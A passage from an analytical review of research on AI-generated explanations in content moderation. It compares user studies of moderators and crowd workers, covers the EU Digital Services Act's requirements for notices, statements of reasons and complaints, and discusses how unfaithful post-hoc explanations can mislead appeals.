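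The low accuracy without a hint is puzzling. If the conversations were typical of the dataset, a participant who always copied the existing label would have been right about 85% of the time, well above the best result in the table. The signals may therefore have improved poor decisions without making participants more accurate than the existing label. The benefit also varied, with estimates from Guo and colleagues implying that roughly one participant in six gained nothing from the signals. Guo and colleagues do not separately report how participants did when a signal was misleading.

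In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave people background information about a post without a verdict on it. Their system is for moderators who judge posts from a culture they don't know. GPT-4o picks out expressions that depend on Korean history, attitudes or internet culture, searches the web and writes a neutral note about them.

An earlier test showed the need for such notes. Two non-Korean students judged 16 translated comments, and both marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive. In Korea, the phrase refers to people who cooperated with Japanese colonial rule, and the dataset's Korean annotators had judged the comment inoffensive.

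Three non-Korean participants judged 12 comments, first without the notes and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 22% to 61%. The study is tiny, and participants saw the same comments twice, so some of the gain may have come from more time to think. Without the notes, they could also answer "I don't know", which counted against them. With the same notes, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 67% to 92%, so on its own it judged these comments more accurately than the people it was helping.

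The full system sends a comment to human moderators only when three copies of GPT-4o label it differently. It labelled 78% of 171 comments correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone, and sent 28 to moderators. But the three copies gave the same wrong label to 31 comments, so no moderator saw those comments and explanations could not help correct them.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a trial in a real review queue, where precision and recall rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The techniques it proposes include filtering out harmless posts, catching human errors and giving reviewers context, so the overall result doesn't show what explanations contributed.

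### The pattern across the studies

| Study | Participants | What they saw | Errors in what they saw | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 professionals | Tagged words | 20% of explanations, by design | 7.4% faster, no change in accuracy |
| Carvallo and colleagues | 100 crowd workers | Tagged words | Not reported | Accuracy up from 67% to 79%, slower |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,400 crowd workers | Free text arguing for a given label | Many, by design | Ratings moved towards the argument |
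| Zhang and colleagues | 454 crowd workers | Free text by researchers or GPT-3.5 | None for researchers, 17% for GPT-3.5 | Larger gains with the researchers' text, slower with both |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 283 crowd workers | Highlights or rewrites | Half of the flags | Less discomfort with highlights |
| Guo and colleagues | 232 crowd workers | Short explained signals | Not reported | Accuracy up from 50% to 61% |
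| Park and colleagues | 3 non-Korean participants | Cultural background | Not reported | Accuracy up from 22% to 61% |

Both professionals and crowd workers generally did better when an explanation, whether a tag or a sentence, was correct, specific to the post and informative to them. The text of a policy rule, the name of the targeted group and a bare label did not help. Wrong explanations misled crowd workers in the studies by Wang and Zhang, but Calabrese and colleagues did not find this effect among professionals. This could be because professionals are harder to mislead or because a tag is less persuasive than a written argument.

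Only one of the seven studies used professional moderators, and it didn't show them free-text explanations. The most relevant evidence on slang and cultural references comes from three people. A better test would show professional moderators posts containing unfamiliar slang, with a correct definition, a wrong one or no definition, and report their accuracy separately for each case.

A platform could use those three figures to work out how reliable a model's glosses need to be. Suppose a correct gloss raised moderators' accuracy by 25 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 20. Glosses would then help on average only if more than 44% of them were correct. In Kim and colleagues' test on recent Korean words, GPT-5.6 Sol defined 23% correctly without help and 70% with web search, so under these invented effects its unaided definitions would lower moderators' accuracy on average, while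 its search-based definitions would raise it.

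## Whether explanations help people who report posts or have them removed

Explanations also matter to people outside the moderation team. Someone who reports a post has to show what is wrong with it. When a platform removes a post, the person who wrote it needs to know which rule was applied and why, and, if they think the removal was a mistake, what they would have to argue to get the post back.

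### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act covers both people who report posts and people whose posts are removed. In the text that the Council of the EU (2022) published, Article 16 requires all hosting services, including social media platforms, to let people report content they consider illegal. They must make it easy to submit a notice with the content's exact location and a "sufficiently substantiated explanation" of why it is illegal. The notice should also include the sender's name and email address, unless it concerns certain sexual offences against children, and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. The current version of the article has applied since February 17, 2024, according to Better Regulation's *Article 16 Notice and action mechanisms*.

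A hosting service can lose its protection from liability if it knows that a post is illegal and fails to act. A notice establishes that knowledge only if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Husovec (2024) explains in *Fair Moderation Process* that obviously illegal content needs little explanation, but if the context matters, the notice must address the obvious reasons the content might be lawful. A report about coded language would probably need to explain the code. If someone reports the French comment about "teachers and Swedes" as racist without explanation, a moderator who thinks it is about Scandinavians will not see the problem. An LLM could help to write the missing definition, but the sender has to vouch for its accuracy.

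Article 17 requires a hosting service to give the affected user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes, hides or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, any use of automation, which law or term the content broke and why, and how the user can contest the decision. It must be specific enough for the user to do so effectively.

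Article 17 probably matters more than Article 16 for toxicity, because much abuse is legal and platforms remove it under their own terms. Ben Wagner reported in a 2020 article, which Husovec cites, that about 96% of platforms' deletions were for breaches of their terms rather than for legal reasons.

An automated statement about one of the earlier game messages might look like this:

> We removed your message "I'll kill their mid again when he respawns" under rule 4, which bans threats of violence, because it threatens to kill another person. An automated system found the message without a user report and removed it. You can complain to us free of charge within six months, take the dispute to a certified settlement body, or go to court.

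This statement appears to cover the points that Article 17 lists, but the reason it gives is wrong. Husovec sees nothing in the article that prevents platforms from generating such statements automatically, and expects larger platforms to be more likely to do so.

The law is stricter about complaints. Under Article 20, online platforms other than small companies must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, so a platform can't leave them entirely to a classifier. Users can also turn to an independent settlement body, but its decision does not bind the platform.

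Some removals, such as those of deceptive bulk advertising, need no statement. Husovec argues that an independent volunteer community, such as one on Reddit, may also be exempt when it enforces its own rules. Volunteers who know the slang may therefore have no duty to explain a removal, even though they are well placed to do so.

### Help with reporting an illegal post

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can help people write the notices that Article 16 describes. The 450 participants, all living in Germany, used a mock social network with a reporting form modelled on Facebook's. Each saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. Both illegal posts were versions of the same kind of case, which was either a banned symbol, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred or the sale of drugs. Participants had to choose the provision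 of German law that a post broke, mark the elements of the offence, cite evidence from the post and recommend an action.

One group of 150 had no help. A second group saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The remaining 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. All three groups chose from the same list.

Each participant with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and deliberately wrong help on the other. The deliberate errors were of three kinds. Near misses pointed to a similar offence, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. Overbroad errors pointed to a related but wider category, such as insult. Out-of-scope errors pointed to something irrelevant, such as forgery of data. In the group that saw arguments on both sides, the researchers introduced the error by giving the wrong provision stronger supporting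 arguments.

| AI help | Correct provision chosen, one suggestion with a rationale | Correct provision chosen, arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was wrong, participants chose the wrong provision much less often with the balanced arguments than with the single suggestion, and their wrong choices tended to be closer to the right one. When the AI was right, the difference of 4.7 percentage points between the two forms was not statistically significant, though an equivalence test did not show that they were equally good. Participants decided faster with the single suggestion in these cases, taking a median of 204 seconds per decision compared with 236.

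If the AI is right with probability c and these percentages hold, the single suggestion leads to more correct choices only when:

86.7c + 46.0(1 − c) > 82.0c + 74.0(1 − c)

This requires the AI to be right more than about 86% of the time. The threshold depends on the mix of errors, because balanced arguments helped more with some errors than others. In the published estimates, the odds of a correct choice were about 11 times higher with balanced arguments for near misses and about four times higher for overbroad errors, but roughly equal for out-of-scope errors, although Sekwenz and colleagues describe an advantage for all three. People probably need little help to reject a suggestion that a hateful post is data forgery, whereas a near miss is easy to believe.

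A good notice identifies the right provision and also gives reasons, which Article 16 calls for. Two trained coders rated participants' written reasons from 1 to 5 on coverage of the legal elements, proportionality, depth and overall quality. The ratings did not differ reliably between the three groups. The form may have helped everyone because it included questions about the elements of the offence and the evidence. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that better reasons would require help with the writing, such as a prompt that points out a missing element.

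The tests do not support the abstract's claim that the single rationale "can degrade" people's reasons compared with unaided reporting. Unaided participants scored slightly lower than those with the single rationale on all four ratings, by 0.05 to 0.15 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The example posts also state their hostility or illegal purpose openly. One calls refugees an infestation, and another offers opioids without a prescription. The study therefore doesn't show whether balanced arguments would help someone report a coded insult, where the arguments on both sides could be based on the same wrong definition.

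### The arguments or the open choice

The two forms of help differed both in the balance of their arguments and in whether they highlighted an answer. People may have done better without a highlighted answer simply because nothing steered them towards a wrong choice.

Compared with correct help, wrong help lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points in the group with a highlighted provision but by only 8 points in the group with balanced arguments. Participants may have weighed the slanted arguments critically, or they may have paid them little attention and relied on their own judgement. Many provisions came with only weak or placeholder arguments, so participants did not always have much to weigh.

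The unaided group could help settle this, because its members chose from the same list without a highlighted answer or arguments. If they also chose correctly about 74% of the time, the advantage probably came from leaving the choice open. But Sekwenz and colleagues tested for a difference in accuracy only between the two groups with AI help, so their tests also can't show whether either kind of help was better than none. A fourth group, with a highlighted provision and arguments on both sides, would separate the two causes more directly.

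### Two-sided explanations of exam answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, come closer to isolating the effect of the arguments, because all their participants saw the AI's answer. They used difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, not toxicity judgements, and recruited high school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

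Each of the 125 participants judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Each other group also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Another model wrote these arguments afterwards.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
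|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust here is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. With arguments on both sides, they accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as with no explanation, but more of those answers were right. Palod and colleagues compare this to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths against its weaknesses. A counterargument may also give readers a specific step to check, which they would otherwise have to find themselves.

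The evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation, but by their own measure every kind of explanation reduced it. They also write that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but summaries of the trace led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones too, and the full trace gave the same overall accuracy as the two-sided explanation (60.4%). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in false trust from 54.2% to 46.9% is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance.

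The comparison with the one-sided argument is somewhat stronger. People accepted 58.0% of wrong answers when they saw only the one-sided argument, and 46.9% when they also saw arguments against the answer. Both groups saw the AI's answer, so arguments against an answer may help even when people know which answer the AI prefers. The gap is much smaller than the 28 points that Sekwenz and colleagues found, perhaps because much of their gain came from not highlighting an answer, but the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

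Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The arguments came from a model that had not produced the answers, so the explanations people rated highest had no connection to how the answers were reached.

Unlike the answer to an exam problem, a toxicity label may depend on the policy. The arguments on both sides of a borderline post may be equally good, so reading them may not help someone decide. Similarly, GPT-3's opposing arguments barely changed average ratings in Wang and colleagues' study.

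### Behaviour after a removal

People whose posts are removed often disagree with the decision or don't understand it. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Palestine and Israel. Ten Arab annotators judged each post. In about 60% of the judgements, they found no breach of Facebook's standards, and in 71% they saw no need for moderation. These figures don't measure Facebook's error rate, because users supplied the posts and may have chosen the ones that seemed most harmless. The paper also cites interviews with 19 Palestinian social media users, which found that the activists among them were often confused about why a platform had removed their posts.

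Earlier research suggests that specific explanations help. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) summarise a 2019 Reddit study by Jhaver and others, which found that explaining removals could encourage people to keep taking part. Zhou and colleagues note that continued participation is hard to interpret, because people may have accepted the rules or learned to get around them. In 2023, Gonçalves and others found that pointing people to general guidelines made a removal seem less fair, while transparent explanations increased trust.

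Their own study covers 11.8 million explained removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They compared users' behaviour before and after a removal and estimated the probability of three outcomes. Self-censorship means that a user posts far less than before, and resistance means that moderators keep having to act against them. Compliance is defined as the absence of both:

P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

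Users complied more and censored themselves less after messages from bots than after messages from people. The average probability of self-censorship was 0.072 higher after a message from a moderator's personal account than after one from a bot, and 0.085 higher after one from a shared moderator-team account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated message less personally, and that an anonymous team account makes an appeal seem hopeless.

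Users also tended to resist less after messages with more causal reasoning or a warmer tone, and more after longer and more elaborate messages. This last association was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems, such as having too little standing on the site to post. Zhou and colleagues think a long justification may provoke people by signalling that the offence is serious. But moderators may also write more when a user is already hostile, which would produce the same pattern.

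This was an observational study, so it can't show that the bots or the wording caused the behaviour. Bots deal with more routine cases, and over half of their messages concerned account problems. The difference between bots and people persisted within each type of violation, but cases of the same type can differ in severity. Only about 1% of all the messages concerned harmful or illegal content, so the overall results are weak evidence about toxicity.

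The study also does not show whether explaining a removal is better than giving no explanation, because every removal in the data came with one. The researchers did not check whether the explanations were right. A user who replaces a banned insult with a coded one and avoids detection would count as compliant, and an explanation that names the offending word might make this easier. Magdy and colleagues report that some Arab Facebook users wrote in an old form of Arabic script without dots so that Facebook's software could not read their posts.

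A platform could learn more by randomly giving users a general notice, the rule alone, or the rule with a specific reason. It would need to record whether users appealed and won, as well as whether they posted again. Otherwise, a rise in compliance could just mean that persuasive explanations had discouraged people from contesting wrong removals.

### What an unfaithful reason does to an appeal

When an explanation gives a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the removal, the post's author may argue about the wrong thing. Magdy and colleagues describe Facebook's former ban on posts containing the Arabic word "shahid", which means "martyr". Facebook reported in July 2024 that it had lifted the ban except for posts that broke its other standards. Suppose that a classifier had learned the old rule and removed a post mourning a dead cousin, and that an LLM then explained that the post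 glorified terrorism. The author would reply that the post expressed grief, not praise. A reviewer might agree and restore it, but the classifier would still remove the next post containing "shahid". If the explanation had mentioned the word, the author could have challenged the rule against it.

The false reason could also discourage the author from appealing, if they conclude that the platform has considered the post carefully and won't reverse its decision. If the author does appeal, the reason may sway the reviewer, as GPT-3's arguments swayed crowd workers, though professional moderators may be harder to mislead.

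One reply is that an appeal is about whether the post broke a rule, not how the model works. Under Article 20, a platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to conclude that the post is neither illegal nor a breach of its terms. A reviewer can decide that by reading the post and the rule. If the post about the cousin doesn't glorify terrorism or break any other rule, the platform should restore it, regardless of why the classifier removed it.

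This reply is convincing for a single post, and it suggests that even an unfaithful explanation can be useful if it includes a gloss of the post. The person who wrote the post usually knows best what it meant. If the platform says that "I'll kill their mid again" is a threat to kill a person, the player can answer at once that the message is about a character in the game. If the notice had mentioned only "violent content", the player would not have seen the misreading. The player's answer rebuts the stated reason even if the classifier reacted to something else.

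Explanations help less when the complaint is about how the classifier treats different groups of people. Malik and colleagues found that adding signs of a speaker's ethnicity could change a model's label. If a classifier removes a post partly because of its dialect and the explanation mentions only an aggressive tone, the author can dispute the tone but has no reason to suspect discrimination. Even a successful appeal would not change how the classifier treats other speakers of the dialect. Someone would have to compare many decisions to discover the pattern, and the written reasons would mislead them.

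The wording of Article 17 also gives some support for requiring faithful explanations. The statement must include the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision", not merely facts that could justify it. If a moderator reads the post and decides, a truthful statement can give the moderator's reasons, and how the classifier works matters less. If the classifier acts alone, a reason that an LLM writes afterwards may not describe what the decision relied on. The article doesn't specify how a platform should establish what a model relied on.

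A platform can limit the damage by having the reviewer judge the post against the rule before reading the model's reason. If the reviewer restores the post, rerunning the classifier without the words cited in the explanation can help show whether the platform should look for another cause before the classifier removes similar posts.
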